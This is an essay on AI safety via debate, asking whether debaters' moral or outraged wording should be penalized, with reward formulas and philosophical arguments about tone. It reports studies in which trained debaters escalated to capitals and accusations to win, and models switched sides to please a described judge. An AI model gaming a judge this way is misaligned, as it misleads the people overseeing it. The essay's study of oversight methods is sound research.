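# Should moral language be penalized in AI debates about moral questions?

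## AI debate, moral language and the proposed penalty

AI debate is a protocol in which two AI models argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge, human or AI, chooses between them. Researchers developed it to supervise AI systems on work that people cannot easily check. A judge who could not find the answer alone may still be able to tell which of two arguments is sound. The judge may also be swayed by the more stirring argument, so a proposed safeguard would subtract points from a debater for moralized or outraged wording. This seems sensible in a debate about the boiling point of a liquid, but in a debate about whether somebody did wrong, it may penalize a debater for accurately describing what is at stake. The options are to penalize such language, to allow it, or to penalize it only when the facts of the case do not warrant it.

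### How the game works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two debaters see a question, each state an answer, and then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Training rewards each debater for winning, and the game is zero-sum, so one side's win is the other's loss. The debaters learn by playing against copies of themselves, as the strongest Go programs did.

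"AI Safety via Debate" uses the example of choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge follows a single line of argument, in which each debater gives its best reply, and needs to settle only the point where that line stops, without hearing all the merits of Alaska and Bali. If Alice had switched to Hawaii halfway through, she would have lost, because switching concedes that Bob had an answer to Alaska.

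All of this depends on the paper's central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, honesty is the winning strategy and training should find it. Irving and his co-authors treated the claim as something to test and offered two pieces of early support. The first is an analogy from complexity theory. Given perfect debaters, a judge able to run only quick (polynomial-time) checks could settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which includes perfect play in board games of limited length. The second is a toy experiment in which an honest program and a lying one argued over which handwritten digit an image showed, revealing one pixel at a time to a classifier that saw nothing else. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time when given six random pixels, but the honest program won 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose the pixels.

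An argument can't make either of these judges indignant, which limits what we can learn from them about moral questions. The paper acknowledges that someone could believe debate works for telling cats from dogs and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions. It also raises the question of whether argument can move people away from moral sentiments that were wrong to begin with. A more specific problem it raises is that, under the rules, exposing one misleading point should be enough to beat an opponent, but if Bob makes a weak point and an emotionally convincing one, and Alice refutes the weak one, the judge may still believe the emotional one.

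### Debates without an answer key

On a factual question, it is clear what a lie is, and researchers can check the judge's verdicts against the right answers. They have no list of right answers for moral questions. A debater can still lie about the facts of the case, but nobody can look up whether an act was permissible, so it is unclear what "harder to lie" would mean for that part of the argument. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) listed as an open problem whether debate's central claim holds for statements that are not easy to fact-check.

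Whether moral language should be penalized in AI debates about moral questions is still open. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) give the best evidence so far that debate works as a training method. They used mathematics problems and a judge weaker than the debaters. Debate closed roughly 45% of the accuracy gap between a model trained on a lone judge's verdicts and a model trained on the answer key, and the judge stayed reliable for much longer. They warn that value judgments "may behave differently", because without an objective standard a judge may find it much harder to tell plausible or flattering arguments from sound ones.

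Moral questions have no agreed correct answers, so Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, defined lying as defending a claim the debater does not believe, whether or not the claim is false. They collected 300 subjective questions, most of them moral dilemmas (a scientist learns that the military will probably use her invention for mass destruction; does she keep working on it?). They asked four models, o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, each question several times and then reworded it. A stable answer counted as the model's belief. They dropped every question on which any model's answer changed with the wording, leaving 145 scenarios.

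Before a debate, the researchers described the judge's character to a model and asked which side it wanted to defend. They wrote these characters to clash with the model's own view. For example, one model put duty above retribution, so they told it that its judge was a vindictive person who liked vigilante justice. Models often switched to the side the described judge would favor, which they rarely did without a description. The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had no such character and was instructed to stay objective. A penalty on wording would not prevent this switching, because the model has already adapted its answer before it writes any argument.

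Each side had three turns in the debates. All four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. But when another model, GPT-5-chat, compared pairs of arguments by the same debater on the same scenario, it rated the arguments *against* the debater's beliefs as clearer, more relevant and better supported. Carro and her co-authors take the persuasion result as support for the claim that lying is harder. They suggest that the arguments against the debater's beliefs may have been rated higher because lying takes effort and produces more elaborate stories, though they doubt how far this explanation from human psychology applies to AI.

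The judge's prior beliefs may explain the persuasion result. In debates where both sides spoke at once, the judge chose the same answer in about 84.5% of its verdicts on a given scenario, whoever was arguing, and the researchers suspect that its prior beliefs were a large part of the reason. If the judge shares most of its moral views with the debaters, which seems likely for models trained in similar ways, then a debater arguing sincerely is usually also arguing for the answer the judge already favours. The study cannot separate these two effects or show how often the judge was right. Its "subjective" questions also cover more than moral ones. Of the original 300, 50 were of the type "Is Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) a threat to humanity?", which is mostly a matter of prediction.

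In experiments like these, researchers also told debaters to use "both logical reasoning and persuasive rhetoric" and to remember that winning was the primary objective. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, gave debaters the same two instructions for questions about little-known science and technology. Human judges still improved, from 41.3% correct before the debate to 57.6% after it, so debates about facts can help judges even when debaters are told to use rhetoric. But these instructions account for some of the heated language in published transcripts.

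Training can add more forceful language without anyone asking for it. When Kenton and colleagues allowed critics up to 150 words, the critics began using bold type and emphatic language. With a weakened judge and an extra round, the debater defending its solution used capitals and made accusations against its opponent, even though the subject was mathematics. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) tracked how a model's wording changed while training rewarded its answers to moral dilemmas. On its first pass through the dilemmas, the model tended to justify its claims with "because"; by the second, it was stating obligations with "must". The reward favoured words of necessity more than any other stylistic feature the researchers measured. A penalty on moral wording would therefore act on something that rewards already influence, intentionally or not.

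### Moral language, moralization and outrage

*Moral language* here means words that evaluate morally, such as "wrong", "duty", "unjust" or "betrayal", whether heated or calm. Some of these are what philosophers call thick terms, which both describe and evaluate. For example, calling a guard cruel tells the reader roughly what he did and condemns him for it.

Becker, Sommer and colleagues (2025), in *The Moralization Corpus*, define *moralization* as invoking moral values to justify a demand or a position, and they stress that using a moral word is not enough. For example, a passage does not moralize if it only reports that researchers collected data on child poverty. It does moralize if it complains that the mayor keeps quiet about child poverty while championing prestige projects, and says that politicians should answer for it. They searched German newspapers, parliamentary records and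 other texts for passages containing words from a moral dictionary, and in most of the passages they found, the word was merely descriptive. They do not treat moralization as good or bad in itself.

*Moralized language predicts hate speech on social media* uses a broader definition, counting content as moralized if it presents something in terms of the good of a unit larger than the individual, such as society. This definition would include a great deal of dry policy writing.

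*Moral outrage* is anger expressed at a perceived moral wrong. (*Twitter (X) use predicts substantial changes in well-being, polarization, sense of belonging* uses a slightly broader definition that includes contempt and disgust.) Moral language doesn't have to express outrage. For example, "The hospital had a duty to ask" is a moral claim stated calmly. Studies of social media make a similar distinction between individual words. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* separates purely moral words and purely emotional words from "moral-emotional" words, which appear in both a moral and an emotional dictionary. The Psychonomic Society's *The Extended Moral Foundations Dictionary* gives "hate", "greed" and "shame" as examples of moral-emotional words.

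The distinction matters because a word list is the easiest way to build a penalty, and the best-known list, the Moral Foundations Dictionary, does not make that distinction. It sorts words into virtues and vices under headings such as care/harm and loyalty/betrayal. According to *Evolution of the Moral Lexicon*, it contains "brutality", but also "compassion" and "duty". A penalty based on the whole dictionary would apply equally to a debater who mentions a duty and one who alleges brutality. Whether more sophisticated software could do better is a separate question.

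A *genuinely moral question* stays open after everyone agrees on the relevant facts, because it asks what is right, wrong, owed or permissible. Many questions only sound moral. Suppose someone argues that a hospital must buy barcode scanners because patients deserve protection from mix-ups. Both sides already agree that patients should be protected, so the word "deserve" adds nothing to the argument. Once they also agree on how many errors the scanners prevent and what they cost, there is little left to argue about. Many real disputes are partly factual and partly moral. One example from Becker and colleagues is a call for a cap on refugees to keep Germans safe. Whether a cap would make anyone safer is a factual question, but what a country owes to refugees would remain in dispute even if both sides agreed on the answer.

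### The penalty, and an invented case

In its simplest form the penalty is a deduction from a debater's reward:

R = W − λm

W is 1 if the judge picks the debater and 0 otherwise, m is the number of flagged words per 100 words of the debater's text, and λ (lambda) is the penalty per unit of m. Measuring m is the easy part. Moralfoundations.org describes the Moral Foundations Dictionary as a tool for measuring the proportion of virtue and vice words in any text, which is nearly the same as m.

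The penalty doesn't change the judge's verdict, but it changes which wording benefits the debater. In a speech of 200 words, one more flagged word raises m by 0.5, so at λ = 0.02 it lowers the debater's reward by 0.01. A debater trained on this reward should keep the word only if it adds more than one percentage point to the chance of winning. The word's accuracy matters only insofar as it helps to persuade the judge. The penalty is a *blanket penalty* because it applies to the wording whatever the facts of the case.

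Penalizing debaters for word count has a precedent. Kenton and colleagues deducted points from critiques and rebuttals in proportion to how far they exceeded a word limit, because in early trials without a limit the critic wrote at great length and almost always won. The limit worked, but it left critics too little room to explain subtle errors. Unlike a penalty based on a list of flagged words, a length limit applies regardless of what the words mean.

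An invented case shows what that difference can do. A hospital secretly enrolled 40 patients in a drug trial. One of them died from the drug, and the results later saved about 200 lives. Both debaters accept these facts, and the question is whether the hospital acted wrongly. Each debater gets one sentence of twenty words.

- Debater A, who says it was wrong: "The hospital betrayed 40 patients who came for treatment, and one of them died in a trial he never chose."
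- Debater B, who says it was not: "The trial produced a clear net benefit, because one patient died and the results later saved about 200 other lives."

A makes a *deontological* case, judging the act by duties and rights that good outcomes do not simply override. B makes a *consequentialist* case, judging the act by its outcomes. Suppose the penalty uses a short list of condemning words, including "betrayed", "cruel" and "unjust". The list should leave out "wrong" so that the debaters can state their answers without being penalized. The penalty would then apply to "betrayed" but not to "net benefit".

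But "net benefit" has moral content too. By using it, B assumes that saving 200 strangers can make up for the death of a man who never agreed to the risk, and A denies exactly that. On the broad definition in *Moralized language predicts hate speech on social media*, B's sentence is arguably as moralized as A's, since it appeals to the good of patients at large. The invented list flags only A's sentence. One flagged word in twenty makes m = 5, which at λ = 0.02 lowers A's score by 0.10. If the judge found the two sentences equally convincing and chose by coin toss, B would average 0.50 and A 0.40.

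## The case for penalizing moral language

A supporter of the penalty can admit that Debater A loses 0.10 for the word "betrayed" in the hospital case and still think the penalty is worthwhile. Without it, both debaters learn over thousands of training rounds how much anger a judge will reward.

### What training rewards

Training a debater to win rewards a winning argument equally whether it is true or merely stirring. If heated wording raises the chance of winning, the debater will learn to use it. Something like this may already have happened with Kenton's debaters, which used capital letters and accusations when debating mathematics problems.

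The formula R = W − λm tells us how large a penalty would stop it. Suppose a debater wins 60% of its debates with heated wording, at 5 flagged words per 100, and 52% with plain wording, at 1 flagged word per 100. Its average rewards are:

- Heated: 0.60 − 5λ
- Plain: 0.52 − λ

Plain wording scores higher than heated wording once 4λ exceeds 0.08, that is, once λ exceeds 0.02. At λ = 0.01 heated wording still leads, 0.55 to 0.51, but at λ = 0.03 plain wording leads, 0.49 to 0.45.

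The argument is stronger when a debater trains against copies of itself. Suppose heated wording beats plain wording 58% of the time, and two debaters with the same style each win half their debates. Switching to heated wording then raises a debater's win rate from 50% to 58% against a plain opponent, and from 42% to 50% against a heated one. Both debaters therefore use heated wording and still win half the time, but the judge reads two heated speeches instead of two plain ones. A λ above 0.02 makes plain wording the better choice for both, without lowering either debater's win rate.

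That tidy result assumes that both sides can do equally well without the flagged words, which isn't so in the hospital case.

A more basic reply is that the calculation gives the same threshold whether the heated wording won by informing judges or by misleading them. Suppose that in one set of debates, judges skim past the secrecy of the trial until the word "betrayed" makes them stop and think about it. In another set, the patients had all signed consent forms, and the word makes judges forget the forms. If heated wording wins 60% of the time in both sets, the threshold is 0.02 in both.

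A supporter could answer that moral language misleads judges more often than not, but only experiments on judges can settle that. The answer may also differ between human and AI judges. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) found that language models give less weight than people do to emotional appeals and more to signs of credibility. Debaters facing an AI judge might then gain more by posing as experts than by sounding outraged, and a list of moral words would not detect that.

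A single λ is also hard to choose. The threshold is the gain in win rate for each extra flagged word per 100, and some words raise the win rate much more than others. If four extra words per 100 add 20 points to the win rate instead of 8, the threshold rises from 0.02 to 0.05. A penalty of 0.03 would remove the moderately effective words and leave the most effective ones, which might be the most revealing or the most misleading.

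### Outrage that costs nothing

When a person gets angry about a wrong, the anger can be evidence, partly because the person gives something up by getting angry. Jordan, Hoffman, Bloom and Rand (2016), in *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness*, tested a version of this idea with money. In their game, a participant could pay to punish a stranger who had refused to share with somebody else. Another participant then decided how much money to entrust to the first one. People entrusted more to those who had punished, and the punishers did return more. Jordan and colleagues argue that punishing is more worthwhile for people who are already trustworthy, so it tends to identify them. When participants could help the victim directly, which is a clearer sign of good character, observers gave less weight to punishment.

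In the experiment, people paid to punish, which is a greater sacrifice than speaking angrily. Still, a colleague who publicly calls the hospital's conduct a betrayal may lose friends or a job over it. A model loses nothing by making the same accusation, and it would have written an equally indignant speech for the other side if the protocol had assigned it that side. A judge who reads a debater's anger as she would a witness's is therefore making a mistake, and the penalty gives debaters less reason to exploit that mistake.

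In *Virtue Signalling Is Virtuous* (2021), the philosopher Neil Levy defends moral signalling against the charge that it is empty display. He argues that moral signals carry higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how other people have judged the matter. If I learn that many people condemn an act with great confidence, I have some reason to think it is wrong, even before I hear their arguments. On this view, a rule against moral display discards information about how many people share a judgment and how confident they are in it.

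I think this is right about a town meeting and mostly wrong about AI debate.

In AI debates, the number of debaters on each side carries no information, because the protocol always supplies one for each answer. Their confidence carries little, because training rewards them for sounding sure on either side. Levy's argument would apply better to debaters that chose their own side and became heated only when they were confident. But when Carro and colleagues let models choose, the models often picked the side that the judge described to them would like.

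Penalizing outrage could make it a useful signal again, but only if accurate charges gained more with the judge than false ones, perhaps because opponents can refute the false ones. The penalty alone can't separate honest debaters from dishonest ones, since λ is the same for both. Suppose four extra flagged words per 100 add 12 points to the win rate when the charge is accurate and 4 points when it is false. At λ = 0.02, the penalty for those words is 8 points, so a debater would keep the accurate charge and drop the false one. A small blanket penalty would work well with a judge that discerning, but it would favor false charges if the judge fell for them more readily than true ones.

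The argument that judges should ignore outrage because any debater can produce it also applies to calm. A model can produce a calm tone as easily as an angry one, and a measured tone can make a weak argument look impartial. By the same reasoning, judges should ignore the air of objectivity around phrases like "clear net benefit".

### Saying it calmly

Supporters of the penalty can also argue that debaters don't need heated moral language, because they can make any true point calmly. Instead of saying "the hospital betrayed 40 patients", Debater A could say that the hospital enrolled 40 patients in a drug trial without telling them. The judge can then decide for herself whether this was a betrayal.

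If this claim is true, a debater who was winning by informing the judge can keep doing so in plain words, and the main reply to the incentive argument loses its force. Otherwise, the penalty removes some truths from the debate along with the emotion. The claim needs testing on particular words, especially thick terms such as "cruel" and "betrayed".

### How people are supposed to argue

Philosophers customarily argue about killing, torture and slavery without getting upset. Joseph Heath, a philosopher at Toronto whom Daily Nous quotes in *Philosophical Norms & Cancel Culture*, calls this custom affective neutrality. He explains it by the difference between entertaining a proposition and affirming it. Philosophers assume that they can discuss an abhorrent conclusion hypothetically, without the emotions that would be appropriate if they believed it. They also reconstruct positions they reject,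 to show that they understand them before criticizing them.

This fits AI debaters rather well. A debater assigned to defend the hospital is entertaining a proposition, whatever it believes, so expressing indignation would misrepresent what it is doing.

Heath also describes a drawback. Over time, he says, philosophers take their neutrality for granted and forget how far the views they debate are from what the public can accept. Similarly, the calm tone of hundreds of defences of secret drug trials could change the sense of what is normal for a judge who reads them, without giving her any argument for the change.

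Derek Bowman, commenting on Heath's remarks, raises a different objection. He argues that asking the abolitionist Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, for a detached discussion in 1852 of whether slavery was wrong would have treated his right to take part in the conversation as an open question. Justin Kalef replies that Douglass was addressing people who already agreed with him, and that abolitionists had to argue their case repeatedly to everyone else. Bowman's objection is strongest when the speaker's own standing is in dispute. An AI debater arguing about hospital patients isn't in Douglass's position, though a judge who had once been such a patient might be.

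*The Epistemic Value of Civil Disagreement* defends restraint as a way to help people find out what is true. It places civility between the vices of "mere niceness", which avoids disagreement to spare people's feelings and so leaves everyone's ideas untested, and "ruthless disagreement", which tramples on the opponent. The paper argues that ruthlessness is self-defeating because people need dialogue to get clear about hard questions, and contempt either ends the dialogue or makes the participants less fair-minded.

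Only part of this argument applies to AI debate. Debaters can't walk out, because the protocol fixes their turns, and nobody needs them to be reconciled afterwards. The judge does need to stay fair-minded, and abuse could make that harder. But the essay's examples of incivility are name-calling, jeering, personal attacks and shouting people down, which are all ways of treating an opponent. "The hospital betrayed 40 patients" is harsh about the hospital but civil to Debater B. The argument from civility therefore supports penalizing insults to the other debater, which is a much narrower rule than penalizing moral language.

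The essay also responds to John Stuart Mill, who thought that manner mattered less. Mill considered the gravest offences in discussion to be arguing sophistically, suppressing facts, and misrepresenting the case or the opposing opinion. A debater can do all of these in neutral prose. A penalty on wording can still be useful, but designers would need another way to deal with the worse offences.

Justin Tosi and Brandon Warmke's *Moral Grandstanding* (2016) is closer to the worry about AI debaters. They define grandstanding as a contribution to public moral discussion made largely to impress others with the speaker's moral qualities. One typical form is "ramping up", in which each speaker makes a stronger moral claim than the last to avoid seeming less committed. Tosi and Warmke argue that grandstanding polarizes groups, makes people cynical about moral talk and wears out their capacity for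 outrage. Calling every misdeed an atrocity also makes the word useless for identifying real atrocities.

A debater has no reputation to improve, but its reward could produce the same escalation, as the self-play example showed. A judge who had heard "betrayal" in every debate would also learn little from hearing it again. A penalty might make such words rarer, and therefore more informative when a debater uses them despite the penalty.

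Tosi and Warmke define grandstanding by its motive. Two people can say the same sentence, one to impress and the other because it is true and needs saying. In their later book, *Grandstanding* (2020), they advise against publicly accusing people of it, partly because motives are hard to know. Counting flagged words doesn't reveal the motive either.

### Rules that developers already have

AI developers already ask their models for something like affective neutrality. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published statement of how its models should behave, says that a model asked whether euthanasia should be legal should generally describe the relevant laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. On controversial topics, the model should avoid "subjective terms" unless it is quoting or citing someone. OpenAI has since revised the document, but the summaries of the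 December 2025 and August 2026 updates in its *Model Release Notes* don't mention any change to these rules.

In one *Model Spec* example, a user asks whether it is better to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder. OpenAI rejects an answer that favours adoption throughout for its "overly moralistic tone". The rejected answer goes wrong by listing only the considerations on one side, and it contains hardly any heated words. The approved answer also makes a moral point, that adopting a dog can save a life, so a list of flagged words would barely distinguish the two.

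Anthropic, which makes Claude, has similar rules for politics. On its own platforms, it wants Claude to use neutral terms rather than politically loaded ones "where possible" and to avoid volunteering political opinions. According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic also told Claude in its standing instructions to avoid persuasive rhetoric. On Anthropic's own test of even-handedness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, compared with 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. So developers can get models to sound balanced, at least in conversations about politics.

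These rules are for assistants, and OpenAI's stated reason for them is that people should form their own opinions without the model steering them. An assistant talks to one user, who usually hasn't asked for persuasion and may hear no other side. In a debate, the judge has asked two models to persuade her, and each has an opponent whose job is to correct it.

Both companies also allow advocacy. Anthropic wants Claude to give the best case for most viewpoints when a user asks for it. OpenAI lets users and developers override the neutral default. In its sample answer for a developer who wants an opponent of affirmative action, the model flatly calls the policy "inherently contradictory". A debater's role is much closer to these exceptions than to the default.

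The default has another exception, which matters more for designing a penalty. When a user asks whether genocide is justified or slavery should be legal, OpenAI wants the model to say clearly that they are wrong. A blanket penalty on moral language would have no such exception, so it would be stricter than the rules its supporters might cite as precedent.

The need to restrain models' moral language is less clear than it once seemed. *Large Language Models are as persuasive as humans, but how?* (Carrasco-Farré, 2024) compared arguments by people with arguments by Claude 3 Opus, a model that is now several generations old. The arguments came from an Anthropic experiment on 56 claims, on topics such as whether shops should be allowed to sell lab-grown meat. The model's arguments contained an average of 12.09 words from a moral dictionary, compared with 9.91 in the human ones. The model used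 more moral words than people did even when its instructions called for logical reasoning.

The model's arguments were about 250 words long, so 12.09 moral words comes to nearly 5 per 100. That is the rate for "heated" wording in the worked example, where the penalty would be about 0.10 at λ = 0.02. But these arguments were not especially heated. More than two thirds of the moral words belonged to the dictionary's virtues, and "protect" was among the moral words the model used most. Carrasco-Farré found no difference in emotional tone between the model and the human writers, although his measure subtracts negative words from positive ones, so an argument full of both could score as neutral. Simple word lists also often fail to detect moral judgments that depend on context, as Zangari, Greco and colleagues (2024) note in *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models*.

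The extra moral words also didn't give the model an advantage. Its arguments in that experiment were about as persuasive as the human ones, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found almost no average difference in persuasiveness between models and people, though results varied widely across studies. Carrasco-Farré notes that his comparison can't establish whether moral words persuade anyone.

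A later study, *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026), simulated thousands of everyday conversations with five models, starting from questions on Reddit, and compared the models' replies with popular human comments on the same posts. Without being told to persuade, the models appealed to logic in 68.9% of their turns, while people did so in 22.6% of their comments. People appealed more often to negative emotions, and only people made threats. The researchers suggest that the models' style may help explain why users see them as objective. The study didn't count moral words, and a chat about marketing is very different from a debate about a patient's death, so the results don't contradict Carrasco-Farré's. But they do suggest that current models don't express outrage by default.

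Instructions can keep models civil even when the aim is to persuade. Stafford's *Language models are persuasive* describes an experiment in which Lin and colleagues told models to make a respectful case based on arguments during an election campaign. The models relied mostly on politeness and evidence, and they still shifted people's attitudes a little. Telling debaters to be civil is easier than penalizing them and doesn't require a word list. A penalty would be worth adding only if training to win made debaters gradually stop following that instruction.

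## The case against penalizing moral language

Opponents of the penalty argue that moral language in a moral debate describes the matter in dispute. In a debate about whether a bridge is safe, nobody would deduct points for the word "crack", even though it may alarm the judge, because cracks are what the debate is about. Similarly, when Debater A says that the hospital betrayed 40 patients, "betrayed" means that the patients trusted the hospital, the hospital owed them honesty, and it broke that trust. Penalizing the word therefore penalizes one of the two answers to the question being debated.

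How much this matters depends on who chooses the answers. If the protocol assigns sides at random, every debater argues for the more heavily penalized answer about half the time, so the penalties even out. In the original game, however, debaters pick their own answers. Suppose the judge accepts "wrong" with probability p when one debater argues each side. With the deduction from the hospital case, arguing "wrong" scores p − 0.10 on average and arguing "not wrong" scores 1 − p, so "wrong" scores higher only if p is above 0.55. At p = 0.52, the judge finds the case against the hospital slightly stronger, but training would still push debaters to defend the hospital.

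Debater A could avoid the penalty by replacing "betrayed" with plainer words, if those words made the same claim and persuaded the judge equally well. Most philosophers who object to rules about tone think someone would lose something by such a change, but they disagree about who.

### Mill and the unpopular side

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) takes up the question at the end of its second chapter. Some of Mill's contemporaries would have allowed any opinion expressed temperately. Mill replies that nobody can say where temperate discussion ends. If the test is whether the other side takes offence, every powerful attack will fail it, because people who can't answer an opponent tend to find him intemperate.

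He also thinks that such rules mainly restrain one side. He would have more sympathy with a ban on invective and sarcasm if anyone proposed it for both sides, but he says people object to invective only when it is aimed at the prevailing opinion. Invective in defence of that opinion wins praise as "honest zeal and righteous indignation". People with unpopular views have to speak with great moderation to get a hearing at all, and they lose ground whenever they slip. A post on the American Philosophical Association's blog gives an example from before the Civil War, when defenders of slavery found abolitionist speech offensive and dismissed it as uncivil.

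This argument doesn't depend on the speaker having suffered a wrong, so it applies fully to AI debate. There, the prevailing opinion is whatever the judge already believes, and a debater who has to argue against it is in the position of Mill's dissenter. In the debates Carro and colleagues ran, the judge mostly reached the same verdict on a given scenario whoever was arguing, which suggests that the judge's prior beliefs can be strong.

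A formula might seem to meet Mill's demand for equal treatment, since λ is the same for both debaters. But Lupia and Norton (2017), in *Inequality is Always in the Room*, warn that inequality can persist in human deliberation even when the procedure looks equal, and the same may be true here. Consider two possibilities, both with λ at 0.03 and with four extra flagged words per 100, which therefore cost 12 points:

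- The words are insults. They add 8 points to the win rate of the side the judge already favours and do nothing for the dissenter. The favoured side gives them up, and the dissenter gets 8 points back.
- The words are condemnations such as "betrayed". The favoured side doesn't need them, because the judge already takes its view for granted. They add 10 points for the dissenter by making her look again at something she had accepted. The dissenter gives them up and loses the 10 points.

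So the effect of an equal penalty depends heavily on the word list. Mill would probably have welcomed the first result. He thought the worst offence of this kind was to brand people who hold the contrary opinion as bad and immoral, and that it was far more important to restrain abuse from the prevailing side than from the other. Anyone who opposes every penalty on wording therefore cannot easily cite him for support.

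In what he calls the "real morality of public discussion", Mill wants public opinion to condemn malignity and intolerance on either side, and to honour people who are calm enough to state their opponents' views fairly. The passage therefore doesn't quite support *The Epistemic Value of Civil Disagreement*, which reads him as leaving temperate speech out of that morality. But Mill does insist on judging each case by its circumstances, which a word list cannot do. In *Deliberation Down and Dirty*, Estlund takes a similar position on political expression, arguing that standards of civility exist but leave room for a good deal of vigorous and disruptive speech.

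Replacing the list with a model that grades tone would bring back Mill's practical objection. If the model is biased towards the judge's opinions, it may rate a strong attack on them as more heated than an equally strong defence.

### Anger that fits the facts

In 1965 the writer James Baldwin and the conservative editor William F. Buckley Jr. debated at the Cambridge Union whether the American dream had come at the expense of black Americans. Buckley conceded that the situation was "dastardly" but advised black Americans to be practical and warned that confrontation would end in violence. In *The Aptness of Anger*, Srinivasan (2018) uses the exchange to examine the common response to angry people that their anger only makes things worse. Her argument has six steps.

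1. Anger presents its object as a moral violation. If a friend betrays me and I am disappointed, I wish she hadn't done it. If I am angry, I imply that she shouldn't have.
2. Anger can therefore fit the facts or fail to fit them. It is apt only if there was a real violation, the angry person knows about it and is angry because of it, and the anger is in proportion.
3. None of these conditions mentions consequences, so anger can be apt and still do harm, including to the person who feels it.
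4. Apt anger has a value of its own. It is a way of appreciating an injustice, which differs from merely knowing about it, just as appreciating a beautiful thing differs from knowing that it is beautiful.
5. A victim whose apt anger would make her situation worse has to give up one good thing to get another. Anyone who tells her to calm down owes her an explanation of why prudence should win.
6. Having to make that choice is itself an injustice, in addition to the original one. Srinivasan calls it affective injustice.

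The fourth step is the easiest to resist. A sceptic can say that what matters is how people act on injustice, and that someone who always acted rightly but felt nothing would lack nothing important. Srinivasan replies that, by the same reasoning, beauty and even knowledge would have no value beyond their usefulness. This shows that the sceptic's position has unwelcome implications, but it won't persuade a reader who accepts them.

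A critic could also reply that the victim may feel angry but should not show it. This is closer to the proposed penalty, which applies only to wording. Srinivasan answers that for most people a raised voice or a grimace is part of being angry, so permission to feel anger without showing it is worth little. In a later interview, Srinivasan and Law's *The Aptness of Anger* (2025), she adds that nonviolent movements do teach their members to stay outwardly calm while angry, but that this takes a lot of training and discipline.

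Bertram (2019), in *Haters gonna hate*, finds Srinivasan persuasive but points out that her argument needs an independent theory of morality to establish that a violation took place. This hardly matters between friends who agree about what a betrayal is, but the hospital debate is about whether there was a violation. Whether anger at the hospital is apt depends on whether A or B is right, so the judge can't use the aptness of the anger as evidence for A, and a designer can't dismiss the anger as inapt without first deciding the debate in B's favour.

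### Tone and moral demands

In *The Uses of Anger*, a speech on racism to the National Women's Studies Association, the poet and essayist Audre Lorde (1981) recalls speaking in anger at an academic conference, where a white woman asked how she felt but added "don't say it too harshly or I cannot hear you". Lorde wonders whether her manner kept the woman from hearing, or whether it was the message, which might require the woman to change her life. She distinguishes anger, which aims at change, from hatred, which aims at destruction, and wants people to express their anger precisely. In return, she asks listeners to put at least as much effort into hearing what an angry person says as into defending themselves against how she says it.

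In *Tone-Policing and the Assertion of Authority*, on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Alice MacLachlan uses Lorde's story to explain tone policing. The tone policer shifts a conversation from its subject to the speaker's manner and refuses to go back until the speaker changes their manner. The only standard is the policer's own comfort or sense of propriety. The proposed penalty is milder because designers fix it in advance for both sides, the debate goes on, and the judge hears every word. It would come closer to tone policing if human raters set the deductions based on how uncomfortable a speech made them.

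In *Anger, Moral Address, and Claimant Injustice*, Tanesini explains more exactly what such responses take away. She argues that anger is a demand as well as a feeling. An angry person tells someone that he has slighted her and, because she has the standing to do so, requires him to acknowledge it. In Tanesini's example, Camilla is angry that her partner always expects her to cook. The partner notices her angry looks and slips away or mutters an excuse. Camilla gets angrier because the partner has recognised her mood but ignored her demand.

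Replying "I can see that you're angry" has the same effect. It turns a demand about the listener's conduct into a report on the speaker's state of mind. Tanesini, following the philosopher Vanessa Carbonell, uses the term "claimant injustice" for cases where prejudice or inequality regularly prevents people from making moral demands that others will take up. Tanesini thinks that calls for civility always risk causing this injustice. They draw attention away from whatever provoked the anger, and they put the listener's hurt feelings ahead of the speaker's injury. Ideas of what counts as civil also tend to follow the manners of privileged groups.

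Tanesini doesn't endorse incivility, and she accepts that calls for civility may have a place. Her argument also has a condition that matters a great deal for AI debate, which is that a listener can disable a demand only if the speaker had the authority to make it. That authority depends on a real slight to the speaker or to someone the speaker cares about.

### Calm as an advantage

In the 1990s, the political theorists Iris Marion Young and Lynn Sanders made a related complaint about deliberative democracy, the view that citizens should settle public questions by reasoning together. Young wrote that limiting democratic discussion to critical argument "tends to silence or devalue some people or groups" (quoted in Hickerson and Gastil 2008, *Assessing the Difference Critique of Deliberation*). She also thought that norms of deliberation wrongly equate objectivity with calm, according to *Deliberation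 as dispassionate and disembodied* (Internet: Knowledge and Community).

In "Against Deliberation", which Peter Levine quotes at length on his blog, Sanders observed that some citizens are better than others at putting their arguments in rational-sounding terms, and so appear to be deliberating already. More pessimistically, she wrote that some people may be ignored however good their reasons are, and that better rules of argument won't help them. According to Scudder (2015), Young and Sanders both hold that allowing only rational argument biases the procedure in favour of those in power.

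Hickerson and Gastil tested part of this by surveying more than 3,000 people who had served as jurors in local American courthouses. They assumed that women or people of lower status would be less satisfied with deliberation if it shut them out. Gender and other demographic differences predicted satisfaction poorly, and emotion was important to the experience of men as well as women. This counts seriously against the claim that calm deliberation leaves some groups feeling excluded. It is weaker evidence about whether those groups have less influence, because a juror can be satisfied with a discussion in which nobody took up her points.

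Levine takes Sanders's concerns seriously but thinks they miss that the powerful also often refuse to give reasons at all. People without power have often challenged them by demanding reasons, and AI debate at least forces both sides to provide some.

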